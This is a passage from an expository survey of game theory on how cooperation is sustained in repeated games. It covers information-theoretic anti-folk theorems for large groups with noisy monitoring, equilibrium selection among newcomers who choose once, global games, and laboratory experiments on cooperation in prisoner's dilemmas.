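To count bits when signals are noisy, Sugaya and Wolitzky use two quantities from information theory. The *entropy* H of something uncertain is the average amount of information needed to settle it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a player who contributes with probability 0.9 has one of 0.47 bits, because the likely answer is easy to guess. Let X be the list of what the players actually did and Y the signal. The *mutual information* between them is the amount by which seeing Y reduces the expected uncertainty about X:

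I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose two players both intend to contribute and the signal shows whether both did. Before the signal, the uncertainty about which players actually contributed is 0.94 bits. With probability 0.81 the signal is yes and no uncertainty remains. With probability 0.19 it is no, and the players still don't know who failed to contribute. On average 0.24 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.70 bits.

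The *channel capacity* C is the largest mutual information that any way of playing can produce. In the example, if each player aims to contribute 76 per cent of the time, yes and no become equally likely and the signal carries 1 bit. That is the most a yes-or-no signal can carry, so the capacity here is 1 bit. A signal with a thousand possible values has a capacity of at most 10 bits.

In the first case, where both players intend to contribute, the signal carries 0.28 bits about each player. The sum, 0.56, is less than the 0.70 bits it carries about the pair. The difference can be much larger. If two players each toss a fair coin and the signal shows only whether the coins match, it carries one bit about the pair and none about either player alone. When the players' outcomes are independent, the sum can never exceed the information about the pair, and the theorem depends on this.

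### Why extra patience helps less than it seems

The other ingredient is the bound on incentives from the section on noisy observation. It appeared in final form in Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*:

gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ).

If signal y has probability p(y) when the player obeys and p′(y) when the player deviates, the detectability of the deviation is the sum over all signals of (p(y) − p′(y))²/p(y).

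One might expect the right side to grow in proportion to 1/(1−δ), the length of the future that the player cares about. It grows only as the square root. The proof follows the variance of the player's expected payoff. To deter a deviation that gains g, the payoff promised for later must depend on the signal, and its variance must be at least

((1−δ)/δ)² × g²/detectability

in every round. Each round's signal is news, so these variances add up. Over the roughly 1/(1−δ) rounds that matter, they come to about (1−δ)g²/detectability, and this total cannot exceed the variance of the payoffs that the player actually receives. Solving for g gives the square root.

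A performance review, for example, matters to a worker only if it comes within about 1/(1−δ) rounds, which is a hundred rounds at δ = 0.99. If each round is equally likely to be a pass or a fail, one round has about a 0.08 chance of deciding a close review. The review may settle a raise worth about a hundred rounds' pay, so the incentive in each round is about 8 rounds' pay. At δ = 0.9999, the review covers ten thousand rounds and the raise can be a hundred times as large, but the chance that one round is decisive falls to about 0.008, so the incentive is only ten times as strong, at about 80 rounds' pay.

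The 2023 bound concerns the average incentive over the whole game, whereas earlier bounds, including that of Pai and colleagues, limit the incentive in each round separately and grow as 1/(1−δ). Both are correct, because a group can make one round decisive by announcing that only that round counts, but then the other rounds count for less. The 2023 bound therefore improves forecasts of overall payoffs and behaviour but not of what happens in a given round.

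Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a converse for signals that are separate and independent for each player. If detectability is large enough compared with 1−δ, patient players can reach nearly every payoff better than the one-shot equilibrium. The gap between the two results can be wide. In their prisoner's dilemma with very short rounds, where mutual cooperation gives each player 1, an average payoff of 0.9 requires detectability of at least twice the discount rate, but their proof that 0.9 is attainable needs about 340 times the discount rate.

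### The limit on large groups

Suppose every player's actual behaviour differs from any intended action with a probability of at least π, independently of the others, and let ū be the range of a player's payoffs. Theorem 1 of the 2026 paper covers every Nash equilibrium. It bounds the gain that players could get in a round by switching actions, averaged over all players and over the discounted rounds of the game:

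average gain ≤ √( δ/(1−δ) × C/N ) × κ × ū, where κ = √2 × (1−2π)/π.

The root in κ applies only to the 2, and C is measured in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats). If (1−δ)N/C is large, the right side is small and play is approximately myopic.

The proof has three steps.

First, the information a signal carries about a player's behaviour limits that player's influence on the signal. A player's action affects the signal Y only through the player's actual behaviour Xᵢ, so if Y responds strongly to Xᵢ, observing Y reveals a lot about Xᵢ. The detectability of player i's deviation is therefore at most κ² I(Xᵢ;Y). A deviation moves at most 1−2π of probability from one outcome to another, and each outcome has a probability of at least π, which gives the ratio in κ. The factor √2 comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates the distance between two probability distributions to the information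 that separates them.

This step requires trembles. Without them, everyone in equilibrium already knows that each player contributed, so a report confirming this carries no information, even though the report would change at once if someone held back. As π shrinks, κ grows without limit and the theorem stops restricting anything.

Second, information adds up. Before the signal, the uncertainty about independent outcomes is exactly the sum of the separate uncertainties. After it, the uncertainty about the whole list is at most the sum. The signal therefore reduces the total by at least as much as it reduces the parts:

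Σ I(Xᵢ;Y) ≤ I(X;Y) ≤ C.

So the players share a fixed budget of C, and the average player's share is at most C/N.

Third, the 2023 bound turns this into a limit on gains. A payoff with range ū has a variance of at most ū², so player i's gain is at most √(δ/(1−δ) × I(Xᵢ;Y)) × κ × ū. The average of several numbers' square roots is at most the square root of the numbers' average, so the average gain across players is at most √(δ/(1−δ) × C/N) × κ × ū, which completes the proof.

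The argument doesn't depend on who sees the signal, so the theorem also holds when signals are private, and even when only a mediator sees the signal and then advises each player in secret.

### The contribution game with a one-bit report

In the contribution game with a 10 per cent tremble, κ is 11.3 and the payoffs have a range of 1.5. For a one-bit report and δ = 0.9, the formula gives

3 × √(0.693/N) × 11.3 × 1.5 = 42.4/√N.

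A contributor in a large group gains 0.5 by holding back. If s is the discounted share of rounds in which the average player contributes, the average gain is 0.5s, so s is at most 85/√N. This limits contributions only in groups of more than about 7,200 players. The limit on s is 27 per cent with 100,000 players and 8.5 per cent with a million.

These figures are far too generous, because the formula has to cover every game. A payoff with range ū has a variance of at most ū²/4, so the formula holds with half the constant, which reduces 7,200 to 1,800. Using the details of this game reduces the limit much further. With independent outcomes, the squares of their correlations with a single yes-or-no report add up to at most 1. All the players' detectabilities together therefore come to at most 0.8²/(0.1 × 0.9) = 7.1, while the general formula allows 89. The variance of the players' payoffs, averaged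 over players, is at most 0.25s(1−s). Putting both into the 2023 bound gives, for large groups,

s ≤ K/(N + K), where K = 7.1 × δ/(1−δ).

At δ = 0.9, K is 64, so in any Nash equilibrium a thousand players contribute at most about 6 per cent of the time.

In perfect public equilibria at δ = 0.9, nobody contributes once the group has more than about 580 players. An earlier section showed that a contributor must change the chance of a yes by at least 1/18, even with the whole future at stake, and that at most 576 players can do so at once. Let m be the largest number who contribute in any round of the equilibrium. Nobody's average payoff can then exceed m/N, so less is at stake, and each contributor must change the chance of a yes by at least (1/18)(N/m). At most 576(m/N)² players can do that at once, so m ≤ 576(m/N)², which means that m is either 0 or at least N²/576. Since m cannot exceed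 N, it must be 0 if N is more than 576. Allowing for the small return that contributors get from their own contributions raises this limit to about 580.

| δ | Group size at which the general formula starts to limit contributions | Largest share of rounds in which 10,000 players contribute, any Nash equilibrium | Group size above which nobody contributes, perfect public equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
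| 0.9 | 7,200 | 0.6% | 580 |
| 0.99 | 79,000 | 6.6% | 70,000 |
| 0.999 | 800,000 | 42% | 7.1 million |

The limits in the last column come from the older round-by-round argument and grow about a hundredfold with each row down the table. The first limit grows only tenfold per row, so it becomes the stricter one for very patient players, even with its loose constant.

The size of the tremble matters as much as patience. With a 1 per cent tremble, κ is about 139, and at δ = 0.9 the general formula restricts only groups of more than about a million.

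### Checking a few members at random

A group can get more information by checking individual members. Under *random auditing*, the group checks each member with probability η in each round and publishes what that member did. About ηN members are checked each round. With two actions, each check provides at most one bit, so the capacity is ηN bits.

The fines from the section on noisy observation also work with checks. Holding back raises the chance of a fine by 0.8η, so a fine of 0.625/η offsets the gain of 0.5. If refusing to pay ends the project, members will pay fines of up to 0.5 × δ/(1−δ). At δ = 0.9 that is 4.5, so checking one member in seven is enough, and at δ = 0.99 checking one in 79 is.

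The number of checks needed grows roughly in proportion to (1−δ)N, as does the minimum amount of information in Theorem 1. The fines use hundreds of times that minimum, so the theorem predicts how the requirement changes with N and δ much better than it predicts the size of the requirement.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's Theorem 2 does not use money. Under random auditing, if (1−δ)N log N/C goes to 0, the players can reach any payoffs that exceed an average of one-shot equilibrium payoffs by some fixed margin. In the contribution game, these include any equal payoff between 0 and 0.5. Their July 2023 draft, in which the group checks exactly M members per round, gives the same condition with M in place of C.

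The method of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, which moves promised payoffs along a smooth edge, does not work here. With N players, N small simultaneous changes add up to a large movement, and the method would need (1−δ)N/η² to be small, a much stricter requirement.

The players divide the game into blocks of rounds, with block length proportional to 1/(1−δ). At the start of each block, a public coin toss determines target payoffs, and the players take the actions that yield them. During the block, each player gains or loses points according to the audits of their own behaviour. The points average zero for a player who obeys and are large enough to make disobedience unprofitable. The totals at the end of the block set the odds for the next coin toss, so a player with many points can expect higher payoffs in the next block.

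The next block can reward a player only up to some limit. A player who reaches the limit through luck has no more reason to obey and switches to a one-shot best reply. The others then adjust, which can spoil the block for everyone. Over a long block, good and bad luck mostly cancel, and the chance that a given player reaches the limit is about e^(−cη/(1−δ)) for some constant c. The chance that at least one of N players reaches it is at most N times as large. To keep this small, η/(1−δ) has to be large compared with log N, which is why the theorem contains a logarithm. Going from a thousand members to a million doubles log N, so the proof calls for twice as many checks per member. Nobody knows whether this increase is necessary.

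Players also cannot push each other to the limit, because each player's point total depends only on audits of that player. The proof therefore needs separate signals for each player.

The theorem also assumes that the temptation to deviate stays bounded as the group grows. It fails for firms that compete on price in a market that grows in proportion to their number, because a firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market.

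### Punishing everyone at once

The trigger strategies in earlier sections, such as price wars and the threat to end the project, punish every member for one person's deviation. Sugaya and Wolitzky call an equilibrium *co-linear* if the players' future payoffs always move along a single line, so that when one player's payoff changes, the others' change in fixed proportion. This includes groups whose members all gain or lose together, and groups split into two camps where one side gains whenever the other loses.

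By Theorem 3, such equilibria are approximately myopic in large groups unless 1/(1−δ) grows almost exponentially with N. More exactly, they are approximately myopic if (1−δ) × exp(N^(1−ρ)) grows without limit for some ρ above 0. This condition does not involve channel capacity, so even a perfect record of what everyone actually did does not help, because the best collective punishment reduces any record to a choice between carrying on and imposing the worst outcome.

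In the contribution game the best verdict is a *tail test*, under which everyone stops contributing for good if too many contributions are missing. Let T be the loss to each player when the group fails the test, measured in units of one round's payoff. The plan has to meet two conditions:

- Deterrence: 0.8 × (chance that one more missing name decides the test) × T ≥ 0.5.
- Affordability: (chance that the group fails although everyone means to contribute) × T ≤ 0.5.

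For the plan to deter players at a loss the group can bear, the chance that the group fails the test by accident must be at most 0.8 times the chance that one name changes the result. Strict tests don't meet this condition in a large group. With a 10 per cent tremble, for example, a test that allows at most a tenth of names to be missing fails the group by accident in about half of all rounds, while one player rarely changes the result. To meet the condition, a large group has to tolerate an absence rate of about 21 per cent, twice the normal rate.

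A large group almost never reaches such a rate by accident, so it rarely fails the test. But a single player then rarely changes the result either, so the loss T must be very large to deter anyone. T cannot exceed the value of the future, which is limited by 1/(1−δ).

The table shows the smallest 1/(1−δ) at which a tail test can sustain universal contribution when everyone sees the full record. If δ is the chance that the project continues after each round, this minimum is the average number of rounds the project must last. The last column gives the same minimum for fines on individuals when the group checks only one member in ten.

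| Players | Missing names that end the project | Average length needed with a tail test | Average length needed with fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 9 rounds | 11 rounds |
| 20 | 5 | 37 rounds | 12 rounds |
| 50 | 11 | 530 rounds | 13 rounds |
| 100 | 22 | 23,000 rounds | 13 rounds |
| 200 | 43 | 14 million rounds | 13 rounds |

For ten players, the collective threat works slightly better than the fines because it uses ten times as many observations. For a hundred, it needs a project that lasts 63 years of daily rounds, and even then each player averages only 0.06 instead of 0.5. Sugaya and Wolitzky read the theorem as a formal version of Hume's remark that a thousand people cannot drain a meadow by threatening "the abandoning of the whole project". Large cartels, such as Quebec's maple syrup federation, punish individual members.

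Conversely, collective punishment works if trembles are rare enough and players are extremely patient, with 1/(1−δ) growing faster than exponentially in the number of players. The group then punishes only if all its members appear to have deviated.

### Which groups can escape

Whether a large group has to be very patient depends mostly on whether its information grows with its membership. A market price, the water level in a shared reservoir or the output of a team is a single number, however large the group. If players of the contribution game see the fraction of contributions with a standard error of 0.05, that signal carries at most about 2.5 bits per round at any group size. Patience, measured by 1/(1−δ), then has to grow at least in proportion to the group size N.

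Ratings on online platforms are different because each seller or host has a separate score, and the pairwise meetings of the previous section are different because every player sees one partner's action. In both cases C grows in proportion to N, so Theorem 1 rules nothing out for patient players, however many there are. They may still be unable to cooperate. In the pairwise games, information is scattered among the players, and the time news takes to spread is a separate obstacle.

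Some groups need little information because few members are tempted to deviate. Suppose one seller chooses high or low quality and many buyers decide whether to buy. A buyer gets 1 from buying high quality, −1 from buying low quality and 0 from not buying. The seller gets twice the fraction of buyers who buy, minus 1 if quality is high. When quality is high and everyone buys, no buyer can gain by deviating, but the seller can gain 1 by cutting quality. The average gain across all N players is only 1/N, so the outcome counts as approximately myopic in a large market and Theorem 1 does not exclude it.

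One bit of public information about the seller is enough to sustain trade. Suppose everyone sees whether quality was high or low, and after low quality a public coin flip sometimes ends all trade for good. With a 10 per cent tremble, Sugaya and Wolitzky's formulas give an equilibrium for any δ of at least 0.59, in which every player averages 0.875 instead of 1. At δ = 0.9, the coin flip ends trade after about 16 per cent of low-quality rounds. These figures are the same for any number of buyers.

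When the average gain is small, a player with a large gain, like this seller, can change the total payoff substantially only by having a large effect on many others. In the contribution game, one player changes another's payoff by at most 1/N. For such games, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that outcomes with a small average gain yield roughly the same total payoff as outcomes in which every player's gain is small.

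These theorems, like the earlier ones, don't rule out the 99-degree equilibrium of the thermostat game when the group is large. A prisoner's gain from deviating shrinks as 1/N, while the bound in Theorem 1 shrinks only as 1/√N. Theorem 3 applies to every equilibrium of the game, since the prisoners all have the same payoff and every equilibrium is therefore co-linear. But it implies only that play is approximately myopic, and keeping the room at 99 degrees already meets that condition in a large group because each prisoner gains so little by deviating.

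### If the noise is shared

All three results on large groups come from a model with independent trembles, although Theorem 2 does not need the noise. An example shows how much Theorem 1 depends on independence. Suppose that in one round out of ten a storm stops everybody's contributions, and that otherwise everyone does what they intended. The players see only whether some but not all of the contributions are missing. Such a partial failure never happens while everyone intends to contribute, but it happens nine times out of ten when one player holds back. The threat to stop contributing forever after a partial failure then sustains universal contribution for any δ of at least 0.53, in a group of any size, although each player's contribution fails as often as under the 10 per cent tremble.

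Sugaya and Wolitzky cover some cases in between. If the noise is common within groups of K players but independent across groups, Theorem 1 holds with KC in place of C. Groups of ten neighbours who share the same weather therefore loosen the limit as much as a tenfold increase in information would. When K equals N, N cancels out of the formula, and adding players no longer tightens the bound. It is an open question whether a version of the results survives under a weaker assumption than full independence, and whether the folk theorem for audits extends to signals that mix several players' behaviour. Sugaya and Wolitzky also suggest combining noisy signals with the obstacles of the previous section, scattered information and players who never cooperate, since a real community is likely to face all of them.

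## Games that already have several one-shot equilibria, 1991 to 2025

According to the anti-folk theorems, large groups with noisy observation end up close to a one-shot equilibrium. The contribution game has only one such equilibrium, so the theorems predict its approximate outcome, but many games have more. Suppose each of N people either joins a new market (action 1), which pays the fraction of people who have joined, or keeps a job that pays a fixed amount c (action 0). If c = 0.6, everyone joining is a one-shot equilibrium, in which each person gets 1, and so is nobody joining, in which each gets 0.6. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*, because each action becomes more attractive as more people take it.

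If all the players move at once, noise does not help select among these equilibria. In equilibrium, a thousand poorly informed people can all join every round, never join, or join only in even-numbered rounds, since each person's action is a best reply to what the others do in that round. Patient players can therefore average any payoff from 0.6 to 1.

In *Meanfield approximation of forward-looking population dynamics*, Iijima and Oyama (2025) get a single prediction for some games with several one-shot equilibria by changing who moves when.

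### One newcomer at a time

In their model the population always has N members. Each member leaves at a random time, after one unit of time on average, and a newcomer replaces them. The newcomer chooses an action on arrival and keeps it for life, as people roughly do with a career or a technology. Newcomers discount the future at a rate r per average lifetime, so a small r means they are patient.

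The population's behaviour changes gradually, even when all newcomers do the same thing. If everyone is in the market and every newcomer from then on stays out, 37 per cent of the population are still in it after one average lifetime and 5 per cent after three.

Newcomers do not know how long the population has existed. They see one signal of x, the fraction of the population currently taking action 1. The signal might be the actions of five people picked at random, or x plus a random error.

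### When newcomers see the exact fraction

Without noise, the model has the same problem as an ordinary repeated game. In the contribution game with a cost of 0.4, suppose newcomers contribute only if everyone else currently does. One free rider then turns all later newcomers into free riders. Existing contributors keep contributing until they leave, so a patient free rider still gets about half the full benefit of 1 over a lifetime. Contributing gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the threat deters free riding. Iijima and Oyama's formula shows that the threat works in any group of three or more if r is at most 0.5.

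The usual cost of 0.5 is a borderline case, where the threat works only if r is at most 2/(N−2). That limit is 0.25 for ten players and 0.002 for a thousand.

In the market game, newcomers can follow a threshold rule and join only if at least some fraction of the population has already joined. With c = 0.6, r = 0.1 and at least 11 people, every threshold from about 24 to 100 per cent gives an equilibrium. There are therefore 765 threshold equilibria with a thousand people and about 7,600 with ten thousand. Nobody ever joining is also an equilibrium. If half the population has joined, a threshold of 30 per cent fills the market and one of 70 per cent empties it, so a forecast depends on which threshold newcomers use.

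### What noise removes

Iijima and Oyama assume that a small change in x changes the signal probabilities at most proportionally, at a rate that does not depend on N. For instance, if newcomers see five people picked at random, one person's action changes the probability of any event by at most 5/N.

Under this assumption, a large population follows a predictable path whatever strategy the newcomers share. The chance that x strays from the path by more than a given distance within a given time falls exponentially with N. The path can be unpredictable when newcomers see x exactly, because when the population is at a threshold, the next arrival or two can decide whether the market fills or empties.

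One person moves x by at most 1/N, which barely changes the path. In any equilibrium of a large enough population, newcomers therefore choose almost as they would if their action had no effect on anyone else's. An action with a lower payoff than some other action at every x disappears completely, as contributing does in the contribution game, because the loss from taking it does not shrink as the population grows.

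The theorem again does not exclude a hot room in the thermostat game. At a given room temperature, all dial settings give the same payoff, so none is dominated in this sense.

### Why only one action survives

A negligible newcomer must still decide whether to join the market. Iijima and Oyama study this choice in games with two actions, where each action becomes more attractive as more players choose it, and they assume that x is observed with a small additive error. If players are patient, the population is large and the error is small, the only equilibrium is for all newcomers to choose the *Laplacian action*, which is the best reply to the belief that every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely. It is named after Laplace's advice to treat unknown possibilities as equally probable.

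In the market game, the average of x under this belief is one half, so the Laplacian action is to join if c is below one half and to stay out if c is above it.

The proof concerns a newcomer on the borderline between joining and staying out. Suppose newcomers join only if their signal is above a threshold near 30 per cent. The population then has a tipping point, also near 30 per cent, above which the market fills and below which it empties. At the tipping point the share of members, x, is steady, so the share of newcomers who join must equal the share of members among those who leave, which is about 30 per cent. The error in the signal must therefore lift it over the threshold about 30 per cent of the time.

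Now take a newcomer whose signal is exactly at the threshold. The true fraction is below the tipping point only if the error was at least that large, which has a probability of 30 per cent. With a probability of 70 per cent the market is going to fill. For a patient newcomer, x then averages 0.65 over a lifetime, while in a market that empties it averages 0.15. Joining is worth

0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.5.

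The answer is one half for any threshold z, since (1−z)(1+z)/2 + z × z/2 = 1/2.

Suppose c = 0.4. A newcomer who sees that nearly everyone has joined expects about 0.5 from joining even if nobody joins later, so joining is best at the highest signals. Let z be the highest signal at which any newcomer stays out. Since everyone with a higher signal joins, a newcomer at z expects at least 0.5 from joining, which is more than 0.4, and should join too. So no such z exists, and everyone always joins. If c = 0.6, the same argument, starting from the lowest signals and working up, shows that nobody ever joins.

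If players are somewhat impatient, joining at the threshold is worth 1/(2+r) + zr/(2+r). The argument therefore still works for c = 0.4 and c = 0.6 if r is below 0.5. The table gives the equilibria at r = 0.1.

| Pay outside the market, c | Threshold equilibria if newcomers see x exactly | Equilibrium with a small error in a large population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Everyone always joins | Everyone always joins |
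| 0.6 | Any threshold from 24 to 100 per cent, or nobody joins | Nobody joins |
| 0.8 | Any threshold from 62 to 100 per cent, or nobody joins | Nobody joins |

At c = 0.4, there is only one equilibrium even with exact observation, because a newcomer just below any threshold gains by tipping the population over it. Noise changes the forecast only when c is above one half. In that case, newcomers just above a threshold join if they can see that the market will fill, and noise leaves them unsure that it will.

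The equilibrium that survives can be the worse one. At c = 0.6, everyone would be better off if all joined, yet a market that starts with everyone in it empties within a few lifetimes.

Older models of evolution in games, in which players adapt by simple rules and occasionally make random mistakes, also select one equilibrium. Iijima and Oyama point out that these models favour the action that is the best reply over the larger range of x, regardless of the size of its advantage. The Laplacian rule takes that size into account too. If joining paid x² instead of x and c were 0.3, joining would be better only when x is above 55 per cent, so the older models would select staying out. But x² averages one third, which is more than 0.3, so joining is the Laplacian action. The older models can also take a very long time to reach the selected equilibrium.

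### Doubt about payoffs

The Laplacian action first appeared in work on *global games*, which have no newcomers. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these games in 1993. All players move once, at the same time, and each sees the payoffs with a small private error. In an example from Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000), investing yields θ − 1 plus the fraction of players who invest, and not investing yields 0. When θ = 1 − c, this is the choice of whether to join the market.

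Players whose signals show θ well above 1 should invest whatever the others do, and those whose signals show θ well below 0 should not. Players with slightly less extreme signals can work out what these players will do, and repeating this reasoning from both ends leads to a single cutoff at θ = 1/2, or c = 1/2. A player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff has no idea how many others have higher signals, and so considers every fraction of investors equally likely. It would be efficient for everyone to invest whenever θ is above 0, so here too players miss some gains they could all have had.

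Iijima and Oyama get the same answer without any uncertainty about payoffs. Newcomers in their model know c and are unsure only about what the rest of the population is doing.

*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2007) summarizes the arguments of critics of global games, who reply that markets also produce public information. A price that everyone sees can serve as a coordination device and bring back several equilibria. This worry may carry over to Iijima and Oyama's model, where each newcomer sees a single signal of the present state and there is no published record that later arrivals could also consult.

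### Earlier results with staggered moves

An earlier section described how prisoners, who all have the same payoff, end up at 30 degrees if they turn their dials one at a time. Lagunoff and Matsui made that argument in *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games* (1995). They argued that in some games the many equilibria result only from assuming that everyone moves at the same time.

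Staggered moves do not always produce a single equilibrium in coordination games without identical payoffs. In Kiminori Matsuyama's 1991 model of industrialization, a continuum of players who know the state exactly each choose once between farming and industry, and the model has many equilibria. Akihiko Matsui and Matsuyama found in 1995 that the *risk-dominant* action, the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action, is the more stable one in such models. In the market game, this is also the Laplacian action.

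In *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*, Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001) let payoffs drift at random, so that either action may eventually become dominant. Players observe everything exactly but can change their action only at certain times. When these opportunities are frequent, everyone switches to the risk-dominant action at the first one. The proof uses the same cancellation as Iijima and Oyama's. About half the opponents a borderline player will meet have already chosen, and a fraction X of them play the action in question. The other half have yet to choose and will play it with probability 1 − X, so the average across both groups is always one half.

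Two other results do not require payoffs to drift. Lawrence Blume proved in 2005 that patient players in a finite population who can revise their choices settle on the risk-dominant action, even if they observe everything exactly. His proof requires each player to have a noticeable effect on the others, so it fails in a continuum. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2018) studied two players who can revise their planned actions at random moments before a deadline. If one outcome is best for both, it is the only equilibrium outcome. If each player prefers a different equilibrium, which one they play depends on the payoffs and on how often each player gets to revise.

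### What the single prediction depends on

Iijima and Oyama let the population grow first and then let the error shrink. If the error shrinks first, the many equilibria return. When a thousand people measure x with an error always below 0.0005, newcomers can round the signal to the exact head count, and the 765 thresholds work again. Among a million people with the same error, one person's action shifts x by only 0.000001, which is too little to detect through the noise. The result therefore suits a national labour market with rough statistics better than a village.

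Lifelong choices matter because people who guess wrong can't avoid the losses by switching. If people could leave an emptying market at once and for free, the borderline newcomer's calculation would no longer apply. If everybody chose at the same moment, they could all join or all stay out whatever signals they received, as in the repeated game at the start of this section.

The model's weakest assumption is that newcomers' beliefs before they see a signal are fixed from outside and allow for every value of x. Iijima and Oyama acknowledge that the single equilibrium may not survive if newcomers instead work out the likely state from the equilibrium itself and think the society is old. Suppose c = 0.6 and everyone has joined the market for as long as anyone can remember. A newcomer who knows this will read a slightly low signal as an error and join, and so will the next one. History is therefore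 probably a better guide than the Laplacian rule for a long-established convention.

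## What experiments and real groups show, 2004 to 2026

The newcomers in the previous section have to choose while unsure what everyone else will do. Economists have found in laboratory experiments that the same uncertainty explains much of how people play repeated games. These experiments and studies of real groups also provide evidence on whether repeated play is as unpredictable as the folk theorems allow, and whether larger groups move towards the one-shot equilibrium.

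### Repeating a game in the laboratory

Experiments cannot last forever, so experimenters end repeated games at random. After each round, the game continues with a probability that every participant knows, and this probability takes the place of δ. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978. Their participants played one repeated game per condition, against a programmed opponent. First-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent when the chance of another round rose from 0.105 to 0.895.

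Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) found that lack of practice explains much of this weak effect. Their survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reanalyses the choices of 2,415 participants from 15 papers. Roth and Murnighan used the payoffs of the partnership from the first section, in different units. The table gives the survey's estimates of how often people would work in the first round of such a partnership, by the number of repeated games they have played.

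| Repeated game | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Both partners can work in equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3. At δ = 0.105, shirking is the only equilibrium, and most people learn to shirk. At the two higher values, working and shirking are both equilibria, and experienced players work about half the time at one value and four fifths of the time at the other.

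In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared repeated prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random with games of the same expected length whose last round the players knew in advance. People cooperated more when the ending was random, as the unravelling argument predicts.

### How confident a cooperator has to be

The condition δ ≥ 1/3 assumes that a partner who works can count on the other to work too. Real players can't be sure of that, so experimenters ask how sure a player must be for working to be worthwhile.

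Suppose the other player follows one of two plans. With probability p they play *grim*, which means cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. Otherwise they always defect. The player has to choose between the same two plans. The sums are easiest if mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round and mutual defection 0. On this scale, g is the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. The discounted averages are:

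| Own plan | Other plays grim | Other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1 | −(1−δ)l |
| Always defect | (1−δ)(1+g) | 0 |

Grim is at least as good if

p − (1−p)(1−δ)l ≥ p(1−δ)(1+g).

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (1 − (1−δ)(1+g−l)) ≥ (1−δ)l, so the player should try to cooperate only if p is at least

p* = (1−δ)l / (1 − (1−δ)(1+g−l)).

Experimenters call p* the size of the *basin of attraction* of always defecting, because it is the share of possible beliefs at which defecting is best. Matthias Blonski and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed the approach in 2001. Experimenters set p* to 1 if cooperation is not an equilibrium. If p* is below one half, cooperation is risk-dominant, as defined in the previous section.

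In the partnership, g and l are both 0.5, so the formula reduces to (1−δ)/(2δ), and p* is 0.5 at δ = 0.5, 0.17 at δ = 0.75 and 0.06 at δ = 0.9. Unlike the equilibrium condition, p* depends on l. If a lone worker lost 7 instead of 1, both partners could still work in equilibrium whenever δ is at least 1/3. But at δ = 0.5, p* would rise from 0.5 to 0.875, and a sensible partner would hesitate to work.

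### Six versions of one dilemma

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested how well these conditions predict behaviour. They recruited 266 students at New York University and gave each session one of six versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The versions combined a δ of 1/2 or 3/4 with a payoff of 32, 40 or 48 points each when both players cooperated. In every version, two defectors got 25 points each, while a lone defector got 50 and a lone cooperator 12. Participants played 23 to 77 repeated games in a session of about 50 minutes, with a newly drawn partner for each game.

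| δ | Points for mutual cooperation | p* | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, all games | Estimated share who always defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 1 | 34% | 10% | 92% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% | 65% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% | 78% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% | 53% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% | 11% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% | 0% |

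Beginners' choices are only weakly related to p*, but when all games are counted, cooperation rises almost steadily as p* falls. In the first row's version, the only one in which cooperation is not an equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29 per cent in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to under 6 per cent after 110 rounds.

In the other five versions, as in the folk theorem, every feasible payoff above the minmax level is an equilibrium payoff. Yet cooperation ranged from 19 to 85 per cent. So it looks wrong to assume, as applied economists commonly do, that people will cooperate whenever an equilibrium allows it, or to assume that they will always defect.

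Even in sessions with p* below one half, cooperation sometimes declined. Participants cooperated less in the last game than in the first in three of the nine. Dal Bó and Fréchette also fitted a learning model to the choices and simulated 1,000 repeated games. With p* = 0.38, simulated cooperation stayed around 40 per cent, while with p* = 0.16 it approached 100 per cent.

The wider data in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey show the same pattern. When p* is above one half, people cooperate about as rarely as in one-shot games. Below one half, cooperation rises quickly as p* falls. In the seventh repeated game at δ = 0.875, 86 per cent cooperated in a version where p* was 0.05, compared with 30 to 35 per cent in two versions where p* was about 0.3. Another index, which measures how far δ lies above the level at which cooperation becomes risk-dominant, predicts cooperation about as well. The two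 indices are so closely correlated in the existing experiments that the data cannot show which is the better predictor.

Chance also plays a part. Participants were 12 percentage points more likely to begin a game by cooperating, usually with a different partner, if their previous partner had begun by cooperating. They were six points more likely to do so if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of five. A few lucky or unlucky games could therefore lead groups with a p* near their members' initial beliefs to quite different levels of cooperation.

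### The few plans people use

The proofs of the folk theorems rely on punishment phases, the phases that follow them, and rewards for punishers, but most participants in experiments use simpler strategies. Researchers have inferred these strategies from long records of choices, and in some experiments have asked participants to write them down.

Three plans together made up a majority of those found in 15 of the 17 versions in the survey, and at least 70 per cent in 11 of them. They are always defecting, grim, and *tit-for-tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action. Tit-for-tat is popular although it is not subgame-perfect. In most versions hardly anyone cooperates unconditionally, so participants do back their cooperation with threats, as the theory requires.

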